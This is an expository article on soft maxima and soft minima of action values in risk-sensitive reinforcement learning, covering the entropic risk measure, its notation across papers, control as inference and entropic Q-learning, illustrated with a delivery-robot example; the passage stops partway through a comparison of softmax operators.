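# Soft maxima and soft minima of action values in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

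## Action values, soft maxima and soft minima, and the entropic risk measure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Much of the computation reduces lists of numbers to single numbers. The agent usually values a situation by the largest of its estimates for the actions available there, and values an action by the average over its possible outcomes.

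Soft maxima and soft minima are smooth operators on a list of values. A soft maximum lies between the average and the largest value, and a soft minimum lies between the average and the smallest. One parameter sets how close the result is to the extreme. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning uses such an operator to represent an agent's attitude to uncertainty, so that the agent can reject a plan with a good average outcome but a small chance of disaster. The most common operator used this way is called the entropic risk measure, and it has its roots in expected utility theory in economics.

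### Action values and the Bellman backup

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with a probability P(s′|s,a) that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

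For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

A Bellman backup recomputes the left side from the current estimates on the right. Repeated backups converge to the true values from any starting guess.

Take a delivery robot at a junction with two routes. The aisle is clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1, while the perimeter path always leads to the same place. Every move costs 1, a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the robot already has action values for what comes next. In a clear aisle, delivering at once is worth 10 and recharging first is worth 6. In a blocked aisle, turning back is worth −10 and waiting −20. On the perimeter there is one action, worth 7. The backup first takes the best action in each next state (10 if clear, −10 if blocked)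 and then averages over the next states:

aisle: −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10)) = 6.2

perimeter: −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3

The robot takes the aisle.

An ordinary backup takes a maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and a mean over outcomes, which it does not. If an opponent picks the outcome, the sensible summary is the minimum. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats the maximum, mean and minimum as special cases of one formula with an adjustable parameter. This formula can replace either the maximum over actions or the mean over outcomes. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) uses it in place of the maximum and leaves the mean alone. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) keeps the maximum and replaces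 the mean over next states.

### Log-mean-exp

The formula is

M_η(x) = (1/η) log Σ_i p_i exp(η x_i)

where the x_i are the values, the p_i are probabilities that add up to one, the logarithm is natural, and η is any number other than zero. The name log-mean-exp lists the operations from the outside in. The probabilities p form the reference distribution, the weighting before any leaning towards the best or the worst. If p is uniform over actions, the operator is the one that Asadi and Littman call mellowmax. The size |η| is the sharpness, and its inverse 1/|η| is the temperature, a term from statistical physics.

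Three limits show what the parameter does. Take η above 0, and let m be the largest value and p_m its probability. Every term of the sum is positive, so the sum is at least p_m exp(ηm). No value exceeds m, so the sum is at most exp(ηm). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

m + (log p_m)/η ≤ M_η(x) ≤ m

Since log p_m is fixed, the gap shrinks to zero as η grows, and M_η tends to the maximum. Because M_−η(x) = −M_η(−x), M_η tends to the minimum as η → −∞. When η is near zero, exp(ηx) is close to 1 + ηx, so the sum is close to 1 + η × mean and its logarithm is close to η × mean. Dividing by η leaves the mean, which by convention is the value of M at η = 0. M_η increases with η unless all the values are equal.

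Worked out for the values 0, 6 and 9 with probability 1/3 each:

| η | M_η(0, 6, 9) | weight on 0 | weight on 6 | weight on 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 1.10 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| −0.1 | 4.28 | 0.511 | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 5.66 | 0.189 | 0.345 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 7.95 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 8.89 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

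At η = 10 the operator is still 0.11 below the maximum. This gap is log(3)/10, the magnitude of the term (log p_m)/η in the inequality above, and it would be larger for a less probable extreme.

The weights in the table are the gradient of M_η, that is, the rates at which it changes as each value changes:

w_i = p_i exp(η x_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(η x_j)

At η = 0.1, raising the 9 by a small amount raises M_η by 0.466 of that amount. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. This is the reference distribution after exponential tilting, which moves probability towards the best outcomes for positive η and towards the worst for negative η. The same two properties imply that M_η never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. With discounting, this non-expansion property makes repeated backups converge to one solution. In most of machine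 learning, "softmax" means these weights, but Asadi and Littman use the word for operators that return a single value.

In the robot's backup, mellowmax at η = 1 would give a clear aisle a value of 9.3 instead of 10, because the lower-valued action, recharging, also affects the result. Using the operator in place of the expectation over next states has a larger effect, which is most naturally interpreted in economic terms.

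### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, introduce risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, yet most people prefer the certain 50. Economists describe this preference with a utility function u that flattens out as the payoff grows. The certainty equivalent of a lottery X is the sure amount c that an agent values as highly as the lottery, so u(c) equals the expected utility E[u(X)].

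Now choose the exponential utility u(x) = (exp(ηx) − 1)/η. It increases with x for either sign of η, flattening out if η is negative and steepening if η is positive. Setting u(c) = E[u(X)] and cancelling the constants leaves exp(ηc) = E[exp(ηX)], and so

c = (1/η) log E[exp(ηX)]

This formula is log-mean-exp with the environment's probabilities as the reference distribution. Applied to a random return, it is the entropic risk measure, which is risk-averse for negative η and risk-seeking for positive η. For the first lottery above, it gives a certainty equivalent of about 32 at η = −0.001, about 5 at η = −0.01 and about 82 at η = +0.001. An agent with either negative value of η therefore chooses the sure 50 over the lottery.

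Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, brought this criterion into sequential decision-making by maximising the certainty equivalent of the reward from a Markov decision process under constant risk sensitivity. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with coining the term "risk-sensitive Markov decision process", and "risk-sensitive" has since often meant using the entropic measure.

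"Constant" has a precise sense. Economists measure the local strength of risk aversion by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x), which for a general utility function changes with the agent's wealth x. For the exponential utility it equals −η at every x, and the only other functions with a constant coefficient are the linear ones, for which it is zero. An agent with exponential utility is therefore as cautious when rich as when poor. The formula shows the same thing directly. If every outcome rises by a constant c, a factor exp(ηc) comes out of the sum, and

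M_η(x + c) = M_η(x) + c

Adding a constant to every action value shifts the soft maximum or soft minimum by the same constant. This is convenient for an agent that plans by backups, because reward already collected doesn't affect the choices still ahead and the backup can place r(s,a) outside the operator. Whether the property is desirable in a model of human beings is debatable. Asadi and Littman use it to keep exponentials of large numbers from overflowing, by subtracting the largest value before exponentiating and adding it back at the end. When η is negative, the value to subtract is the smallest.

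Planning backwards also requires a risk measure that can be applied in stages. Applying M_η to each group of outcomes, and then to the resulting numbers weighted by the groups' probabilities, gives the same result as applying it to all the outcomes at once, because each inner logarithm cancels against the outer exponential. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, state that among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the entropic measure has this property. The property explains much of the measure's popularity in reinforcement learning, where nearly every algorithm works backwards from later values to earlier ones.

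The robot's choice changes if it uses the entropic risk measure instead of the mean over next states. At η = −0.1, the aisle's two outcomes, 10 and −10, have an entropic value of 5.06, compared with a mean of 8. The aisle's action value becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5.06 = 3.6. The perimeter involves no chance, so its value stays at 5.3, and the robot now takes that route. The switch happens at about η = −0.044, and the robot still takes the aisle if η is closer to zero.

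### Mean and variance

For small η there is a more familiar way to read the measure. Carrying the expansion around η = 0 one step further than the proof of the limit gives

M_η(X) ≈ E[X] + (η/2) Var[X]

so a risk-averse agent subtracts a multiple of the variance and a risk-seeking agent adds one. *RASR*, a 2022 paper on planning with an uncertain model (*RASR* (2022)), records that the formula is exact when X has a Gaussian distribution.

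For other distributions the approximation can be badly wrong. The values 0, 6 and 9 have variance 14. At η = −0.1 the approximation gives 4.30, close to the true 4.28, but at η = −1 it gives −2, which is below the lowest value, while M_η always stays within the range of the values. In the robot's case, a smaller error reverses the ranking. The lottery's two outcomes have mean 8 and variance 36, so at η = −0.05 the approximation gives 7.1, just above the perimeter's 7, whereas the exact figure is 6.8. The variance treats upward and downward deviations alike, but when η is negative the exponential gives more weight to downward ones, such as the rare blocked aisle. A designer who chooses η as if it were only a penalty on variance will therefore get more caution than expected when there is a small chance of a bad outcome.

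### η has units

Adding a constant to the rewards passes straight through the operator. Multiplying them by a constant does not. For any positive c,

M_η(cx) = c M_cη(x)

so scaling the rewards up by ten has the same effect on the agent's preferences as scaling the sharpness up by ten. The values 0, 60 and 90 at η = −0.1 reduce to 11.0, which is ten times the table's entry for η = −1. Ten times the entry for η = −0.1 would have been 42.8.

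Changing the unit of reward without adjusting η can reverse the robot's choice. At η = −0.02, the robot values the aisle at 5.8 and takes it. Suppose an engineer re-expresses every reward in a unit a tenth the size, which multiplies the numbers by ten, and leaves η at −0.02. The aisle's value is now −3.2 and the perimeter's is 53, so the robot takes the perimeter even though the warehouse hasn't changed.

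The exponent ηx must be a pure number, so η has units of 1/reward and the temperature 1/|η| has units of reward. This makes the temperature easier to interpret. When the values differ by much less than the temperature, the result stays near the mean. When they differ by much more, it moves towards an extreme, though the difference must be larger if that extreme is improbable. Ortega and colleagues, who interpret η as a limit on how much an agent can deliberate, describe it as an exchange rate between information and utility, so its value is meaningful only when the units of both are specified.

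Authors differ somewhat on how much the dependence on reward scale matters. Su and colleagues count it as one of the measure's two significant limitations, the other being that its parameter is hard to interpret. They instead use a related measure, entropic value at risk, which optimises over η and so avoids the scale problem. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, call the dependence problematic in finance, where outcomes come in different currencies, but add that rewards in MDPs are typically normalised, which partly mitigates the problem. Normalising helps within a single problem, but it doesn't make a value of η transferable to others, because dividing the rewards by ten without changing η makes the agent a tenth as sensitive to the same risks. Marthe and colleagues sum rewards between −1 and 1 over a fixed number of steps,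 while Bahrami and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, discounted over an infinite horizon, so a sharpness of 1 represents a different attitude to risk in each paper.

Discounting rescales returns, so it also changes the effective risk parameter. By the formula above, the measure of a return that begins one step later is M_η(γX) = γ M_γη(X). An agent that applies the entropic measure once, to the whole discounted return, has sharpness |η| now, γ|η| at the next step and γ²|η| at the one after, so it is more neutral towards risks further in the future. Su and colleagues therefore list its optimal policy as one that may depend on the time step as well as the state. Bahrami and colleagues instead apply the measure at every step with the same parameter, as in the robot's backup, and a policy that depends only on the state is then optimal. The two objectives are the same only when there is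 no discounting.

### Converting the notations

Bahrami and colleagues remark on a "lack of consensus" about the sign of the parameter, and the notation varies too. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses β for a parameter of either sign, and the measure approaches the largest outcome as β goes to plus infinity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses λ both for a positive degree of risk aversion and for the tail level of entropic value at risk. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) treats the measure as a risk to be minimized, so it is the negative of a certainty equivalent.

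| Formula as printed | Where | Risk-averse when | In terms of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωx)] | Asadi and Littman | ω < 0 | η = ω |
| (1/α) log Σ Q exp(αU) | Ortega and colleagues | α < 0 | η = α |
| (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] | Marthe and colleagues | β < 0 | η = β |
| −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | Su and colleagues; Bahrami and colleagues | β > 0 | η = −β |
| −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)] | Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | γ > 0 | η = −γ |
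| −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)] | *RASR* | α > 0 | η = −α |
| −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)] | *Robust Markov Decision Processes* | λ > 0 | η = −λ |
| (1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], to be minimised | *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* | β > 0 | η = −β, and M_η is minus the printed formula |

Some of these letters mean different things in different papers. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use γ for the risk parameter and β for the discount factor, the reverse of the notation in Bahrami and colleagues. Ortega and colleagues use Q for the reference distribution, not for action values. Papers on control often take X to be a cost, so a large X is bad and a positive exponent is risk-averse. The identity M_η(−x) = −M_−η(x) converts the result back to rewards. When a paper leaves the convention unclear, the quickest check is to let its parameter grow very large and see whether the formula returns the best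 outcome or the worst.

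## Deciding what to average over and in which direction

Before choosing η, a designer has to decide which values go into the formula, how to weight them, and whether the result should lean towards the best or the worst of them. In the robot's backup, the formula can replace either the maximum over actions or the mean over next states, but the sign that suits one is usually wrong for the other.

### Who makes the choice

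An agent that will sometimes pick an action other than its best can value a state by a soft maximum instead of the maximum. If the designer wants caution, a soft minimum can replace the mean over random outcomes. Ortega and colleagues call a choice friendly, indifferent or adversarial depending on whether it should be valued by the maximum, the mean or the minimum. They point out that what matters for planning is how far the choice tends to favour the agent, not whether the agent makes it. If a colleague reliably cleared the aisle whenever the robot approached, a positive η over that outcome would be reasonable, even though the robot doesn't control the colleague.

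Conversely, a positive η isn't always appropriate for an agent's own actions. During learning, most agents take some actions at random to explore. Suppose that in a blocked aisle the robot turns back (worth −10) 95% of the time and waits (worth −20) the other 5%. The maximum, −10, ignores the exploration. The mean under the robot's actual policy is −10.5, and a soft minimum at η = −0.1 with the same weights gives −10.8. With uniform weights, the same soft minimum gives −16.2, because it treats waiting as if it happened half the time. A soft minimum meant to account for accidents during exploration should therefore use the agent's actual policy as its reference distribution.

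Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, have a different reason for taking a soft minimum over an agent's own actions. Their agent learns separate action values from rewards and punishments, and η can be positive for the rewards and negative for the punishments. In two small test environments, punishments failed to propagate effectively to earlier states unless η was negative. In the limiting case of a hard maximum, a state with even one harmless action has a maximum punishment value of zero, so no punishment propagates from it to earlier states. The punishment values are meant to show where the worst outcomes lie, not to predict what the agent will do, and the agent reverses their sign to steer away from those outcomes.

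### One parameter for each node

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, put all these cases into a single equation. They describe a decision problem as a tree in which every node is a point where something happens next: the agent acts, chance intervenes or an opponent moves. Each node n has its own parameter η_n, and its value is

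V(n) = (1/η_n) log Σ_i p_i exp(η_n [r_i + V(n_i)])

The sum runs over the branches leaving the node. Branch i has reference probability p_i, pays reward r_i and leads to node n_i. The calculation starts at the ends of the tree and works back to the root. Familiar decision rules appear when the parameters go to their limits:

| η where the agent chooses | η at chance nodes | η where an opponent chooses | Resulting rule |
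|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0 | none present | expectimax, which is the Bellman equation |
| +∞ | none present | −∞ | minimax, for games such as chess |
| +∞ | 0 | −∞ | expectiminimax, for games with dice such as backgammon |
| +∞ | finite, negative | none present | risk-averse control with the entropic measure |
| finite, positive | 0 | none present | maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied |

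Ortega and Braun derive the first three rows, and the last two follow from the same equation.

Their derivation also explains what the sign means. Log-mean-exp is the solution of an optimisation problem. For positive η, M_η(x) is the largest value, over all probability distributions q, of

Σ_i q_i x_i − (1/η) Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i)

For negative η it is the smallest value of the same expression. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the reference distribution p. The best q is the exponentially tilted distribution from the previous section. So η sets the penalty for shifting the probabilities away from p, which is 1/|η| per unit of divergence. The agent shifts them at a choice node with positive η, and an imaginary opponent shifts them at a chance node with negative η.

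Giving each node its own parameter takes some work. If one applies the expression above to whole paths through the tree, every node gets the same η, and so chance nodes lean towards good outcomes exactly as much as choice nodes do. Ortega and Braun show how to convert. To change the parameter from η to η′ while keeping p and q as they are, one replaces each utility x_i by

x_i − (1/η − 1/η′) log(q_i/p_i)

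With this correction at every node, the total for the tree splits into one optimisation per node, and the planner can solve these from the last step backwards.

They also interpret η computationally, as the number of samples an agent draws before keeping the best one (or the worst, if η is negative). The theorem behind this interpretation bounds the difference between the tilted distribution and the distribution of the best of η samples by a quantity that shrinks exponentially as η grows. This result is weaker than it looks, because both distributions concentrate on the single best item as η grows and would have to agree in the limit anyway. The interpretation is a helpful intuition about effort, but we learn little from it about moderate η.

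### A worked tree, and an agent that chooses its luck

The robot's problem has a choice of route, then a chance event, then another choice. Give the choices η = 1 with uniform weights and the chance event η = −0.1 with its true probabilities. In a clear aisle the soft maximum of 10 and 6 is 9.33. In a blocked aisle the soft maximum of −10 and −20 is −10.69. The soft minimum over the two outcomes is

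−10 × log(0.9 × exp(−0.933) + 0.1 × exp(1.069)) = 4.38

so the aisle is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.38 = 2.9, against 5.3 for the perimeter. A soft maximum over the two routes then puts 91% of the weight on the perimeter.

The loaded-dice interpretation gives the same number. The tilt raises the probability of a blockage from 0.10 to 0.45, and at that probability the average outcome is only 0.29. The divergence is 0.409, and multiplying it by its weight of 10 adds 4.09, for a total of 4.38.

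The table keeps η = 1 for the choices and varies only the parameter at the chance event.

| η over outcomes | Implied probability of a blockage | Value of the aisle | Value of the perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.0000000002 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The last row shows a common error, which is to apply a soft maximum with a single positive η to the whole backup, including the transitions. The robot then plans as if the aisle were practically never blocked. Even if the odds were reversed, so that the aisle was clear only one time in ten, the aisle would still have a value of 5.32, slightly above the perimeter's. A mean over outcomes would give −8.8.

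By the inequality from the previous section, M_η is at least m + (log p_m)/η for positive η. At η = 1, if the best outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the value is therefore at most 13.8 below that outcome. A ticket that pays 100 with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.0001 on average, but the formula values it at 86.2, as though the agent could decide whether the ticket wins.

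### Control as inference

The same error follows from the mathematics of control as inference, a well-known family of methods that turn planning into a probability problem. The designer attaches to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "optimal", whose probability of being true is proportional to exp(r(s,a)), and then computes how likely each action is given that the variable is true at every step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this approach is appealing because every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate algorithm for reinforcement learning.

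Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of everything random, not just the actions. Someone who studies only rich people will find lottery winners among them, and may conclude that buying tickets is a good plan. In the survey's notation, the exact backup is r(s,a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)], whose second term is the log-mean-exp over next states with η = 1/τ. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that an agent using these values might take extremely risky actions as long as a high reward has some non-zero probability. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. If every action has only one possible next state, conditioning can't change that state's probability, and the problem disappears.

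The usual remedy is to consider only distributions that keep the true transition probabilities and vary the policy, and to choose the one closest to the exact answer in KL divergence. This gives a soft maximum over actions and an ordinary mean over next states, which is the last row of the table of decision rules. Without this restriction, approximate inference can bring the optimism back. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that in a "mean-field" version, which also has a free factor for the dynamics, the solution again tilts towards high-value next states.

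The economics survey calls the optimism an artifact, but *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) discusses optimism as a benefit for exploration. An agent that overrates uncertain actions will at least try them. This argument applies much better to learning in a simulator than to a finished system, and even in a simulator the designer may not control the amount of optimism. The paper describes its own inference-based controller as inherently risk-seeking, and the effective risk-seeking increases as the average cost falls, so the agent becomes most optimistic when it is already performing well.

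In 2024 Ito and Kashima, in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case. They work with costs, so their parameter has the opposite sign from η here. After conversion, minimising the divergence of order 1 − η is the same as maximising

M_η( Σ_t [r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)] )

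for any η below 1, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The backup that solves this problem uses sharpness 1 over actions, whatever the value of η, and log-mean-exp with parameter η over next states. Negative η gives a cautious agent. As η goes to zero the method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy control. As η approaches 1, the policy approaches the exact answer of control as inference, which until then had no clear interpretation as the solution of a control problem when transitions are random. Exact inference therefore amounts to using the same positive parameter for choices and luck, as in the last row of the robot's table.

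A cautious version of this agent is not averse to the randomness of its own policy. At the optimum, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, and the agent is equally well off whichever action it draws. Ito and Kashima prove that with deterministic transitions the optimal policy is the same for every permitted η.

In a small experiment, they trained controllers to swing up a simulated pendulum of length 1.0 and tested one controller per setting on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Risk-averse controllers lost less performance, and the distribution of costs stayed roughly the same only at η = −0.02. At a length of 1.5, the risk-neutral controller developed a second cluster of runs with high costs, and risk-seeking controllers were even less robust. These results agree with the theory, but one task and one selected controller per setting are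 too little evidence to establish how large the benefit is elsewhere.

### The value of a fixed policy

So far the soft maximum over actions has represented choosing. Evaluating a policy that already exists is a different problem, since its actions are then random draws just like the transitions. A risk-averse evaluator should apply the same negative η to both:

V(s) = (1/η) log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(η Q(s,a))

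Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ/η) log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp(η V(s′))

These are the entropic Bellman equations. The first line averages over the policy's actions and the second over the environment's transitions. Taking log-mean-exp in stages gives the same result as taking it all at once, so one can merge the two averages into a single average over pairs of next state and next action. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the planner replaces the first line with max_a Q(s,a) and leaves the second as it is.

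If the policy is deterministic, the first line just picks out one action. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes out what the equations then compute:

V(s₀) = r₀ + γ M_η( r₁ + γ M_η( r₂ + γ M_η( … ) ) )

Each M_η covers the uncertainty of one transition.

### Why other utilities don't allow this

This kind of recursion needs an operator with two properties from the previous section. It must give the same result whether applied in stages or all at once, and adding a reward already received to every outcome must change the result by exactly that reward. Only the second property restricts the choice of utility function. Every certainty equivalent has the first, because replacing a group of outcomes by its certainty equivalent leaves the expected utility unchanged.

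An agent with square-root utility values a fair coin flip for 0 or 100 at 25 if it has nothing, and at 49.4 if it has already collected 1000. The value of future rewards depends on past ones, so the planner needs to know more than the current state. Only utilities with a constant Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the linear and the exponential, avoid this.

The general theorem also covers preferences that don't come from a utility function. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) states that the entropic family is the only one that is law-invariant, relevant, time-consistent and cash-invariant. Law-invariant means that only the distribution of outcomes matters, and relevant means roughly that no outcome with positive probability is ignored. Time-consistent means that later evaluations don't overturn earlier ones, and cash-invariant means that a sure payment adds exactly its own amount. One consequence,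 in the paper's application to hedging a financial position, is that an early loss doesn't change the trader's later trades. Some investors would want it to, which gives them a reason to choose another measure.

CVaR, the mean of the worst α share of returns, is cash-invariant but can give a different value when applied in stages. For example, suppose two fair coins are flipped and each head scores 1. The worst half of the outcomes consists of no heads (probability 1/4) and half of the cases with one head (another 1/4), so the CVaR of the total score at level 0.5 is 0.5. In stages, the second flip has a CVaR of 0 whatever the first coin showed, and so does the first flip, so the result is 0. The entropic measure at η = −1 gives 0.76 whether it is applied to the total or in stages.

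Researchers can work around this by enlarging the state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes one option, which is to store the reward collected so far. A more popular option was to store a current risk level between 0 and 1, which makes the enlarged problem smaller. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that for CVaR this second method can return the wrong policy, however finely one divides the risk levels. The method evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but to optimise, it swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over risk levels, and the two orders can give different answers. The result contradicted optimality claims in several published papers. It does not affect the method of storing past rewards, and a risk-level method does work for VaR, the α-quantile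 of the return. The uniqueness theorem therefore means that only the entropic family works *without* extra state, and the mistaken claims about CVaR suggest that the extra state is easy to get wrong.

### Risk on the whole return or afresh at each step

With discounting, the designer has to choose between applying the entropic measure once, to the whole return, and applying it afresh at every step. For the whole return, the Bellman equations need the shrinking parameter that the previous section described, which is ηγᵗ at time t:

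V_t(s) = M over actions of Q_t(s,a), with parameter ηγᵗ

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × M over next states of V_t+1(s′), with parameter ηγᵗ⁺¹

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* attributes this method to Chung and Sobel (1987) and notes its price, which is that the optimal policy is no longer stationary: it can choose differently in the same state at different times. (The paper prints the factor as γ to the power −h at step h. For the return still to come, measured from step t, the scaling rule gives γᵗ.)

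Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example with a discount factor of 1/2 in which a risk-averse agent chooses every other period between a gamble with mean 2 and a safer one with mean 1.4. The agent prefers the safer gamble only while the accumulated discount is above about 0.456. It therefore chooses the safer gamble in period 0, when the accumulated discount is 1, and the riskier one from period 2 on, when the accumulated discount is 1/4 or less. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also cite a 1976 proof by Jaquette that, for a finite set of states, the optimal policy under this objective eventually stops changing.

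The step-by-step objective is the nested formula above, and its stationary optimal policy is easier to compute and store. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* contrasts risk over the whole trajectory with risk "locally at each step". The local version is harder to interpret because its value depends on both the distribution of total returns and when the agent receives information.

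Suppose γ is 0.5 and a reward of +4 or −4, with equal chances, will arrive after two transitions. Applying η = −1 to the whole return gives a parameter of −0.5 at the first transition and −0.25 at the second, and a value of −0.43. The step-by-step version with η = −0.5 throughout also gives −0.43 if the first transition determines the outcome. If the second transition determines it, the value drops to −0.66, although the possible returns and their probabilities are the same. Su and colleagues object to nested risk measures in general because of this dependence on the sequence of rewards, which they call complex and unpredictable.

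Su and colleagues prefer to drop discounting and let the process end at random, in which case the two objectives coincide and a stationary policy is optimal for the entropic measure. A discount of 0.9 and a 10% chance of ending at each step are interchangeable for a risk-neutral agent, but they can give very different values for a risk-sensitive one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step. Under discounting, its total is −10 for certain, so its attitude to risk doesn't matter. Under random termination, the number of steps varies around a mean of 10, and the entropic value is −13.4 at η = −0.05 and −30.3 at η = −0.1. Below about η = −0.105 it is minus infinity, because the penalty on long runs grows faster than their probability shrinks. A designer who uses γ as a stand-in for the chance that a task ends will therefore miss the risk that comes from not knowing how long the task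 will last.

If the designer cares about the final total, as with a budget, the risk measure belongs on the whole return. If the agent must stay equally cautious however long it has been running, applying the measure at each step is more suitable, and most recent work on learning algorithms does this.

### Q-learning under the step-by-step form

Q-learning learns action values from experience, without a model of the environment. After each transition it moves Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′). The entropic version is harder because the average over next states is inside a logarithm. The logarithm of a single sampled exponential is the sampled value itself, so naive updates from single transitions would average those values and lose the sensitivity to risk.

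*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives two solutions. It starts from the backup r(s,a) + γ M_η(max_a′ Q(s′,a′)) with a fixed negative η. The maximum and the log-mean-exp M_η are both non-expansions, so with discounting this backup has exactly one fixed point.

Their first algorithm keeps a second table g, which estimates the average inside the logarithm. After each transition it makes the updates

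g(s,a) ← g(s,a) + b [exp(η r/γ + η max_a′ Q(s′,a′)) − g(s,a)]

Q ← Q + a [(γ/η) log g − Q]

where the step size a shrinks faster than b. From the point of view of g, Q is then almost standing still, so g has time to settle on the right average. The authors prove that Q converges to the solution with probability one. If the samples are independent and cover all state–action pairs, the expected error falls at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to 1/√n after n updates.

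The second algorithm stores exponentiated values, so one transition gives an unbiased estimate and a single table is enough. It also converges with probability one, but the authors could prove a rate only for a simplified case with a single number. Both algorithms need a table entry for every state and action. Their sample needs in practice and the effects of replacing the table with a neural network are separate problems.

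The solution can differ greatly from the risk-neutral one. For example, with γ = 0.9 and η = −0.1, an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a risky action for a reward of 1, with a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 at every step forever. The risk-neutral values are 0.83 for the safe action and 0.92 for the risky one, so a risk-neutral agent takes the risk. The entropic values are 0 and −47.6, so an agent using them stays safe.

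The paper distinguishes the step-by-step objective from exponential utility of the whole discounted return in its introduction, but wrongly equates them in a later theorem and concludes that the learned policy maximises whole-return utility among stationary policies. The coin flip above is a counterexample when the second transition determines the outcome. In the paper's exponentiated units, the solution of the backup is 1.94, while the expected exponential of the negated whole return is 1.54. The proof needs two inequalities, but only the one that makes the backup's solution more pessimistic than the whole-return value is valid. The difference can change decisions. An agent using the learned values would accept a sure −0.55 in place of the coin flip, while one maximising whole-return utility would refuse it. The convergence proofs don't rely on the mistaken theorem, so the algorithms still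 learn the step-by-step values. A user who wants exponential utility of the whole return needs the time-dependent parameter ηγᵗ instead.

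## Choosing the formula: log-mean-exp, log-sum-exp or Boltzmann average

In papers on reinforcement learning, "softmax" can mean any of three operators that return different numbers. One is log-mean-exp, M_η. Another, log-sum-exp, is the same formula without the reference probabilities:

L_η(x) = (1/η) log Σ_i exp(η x_i)

The remaining one is the Boltzmann average, which is the mean of the values under the exponentially tilted weights w_i from the first section:

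B_η(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i

Lee and Na (2024), in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning*, define the three side by side for a list of action values, with uniform p and a temperature equal to 1/η. All of them approach the maximum as η grows, but at moderate sharpness they can be far apart. For the values 0, 6 and 9 used earlier:

| η | log-mean-exp | log-sum-exp | Boltzmann average |
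|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.10 | −0.003 | 0.02 |
| −0.1 | 4.28 | −6.71 | 3.56 |
| 0.1 | 5.66 | 16.64 | 6.26 |
| 1 | 7.95 | 9.05 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 8.89 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

With uniform p, two identities connect the columns:

L_η = B_η + H(w)/η

M_η = B_η − KL(w‖p)/η

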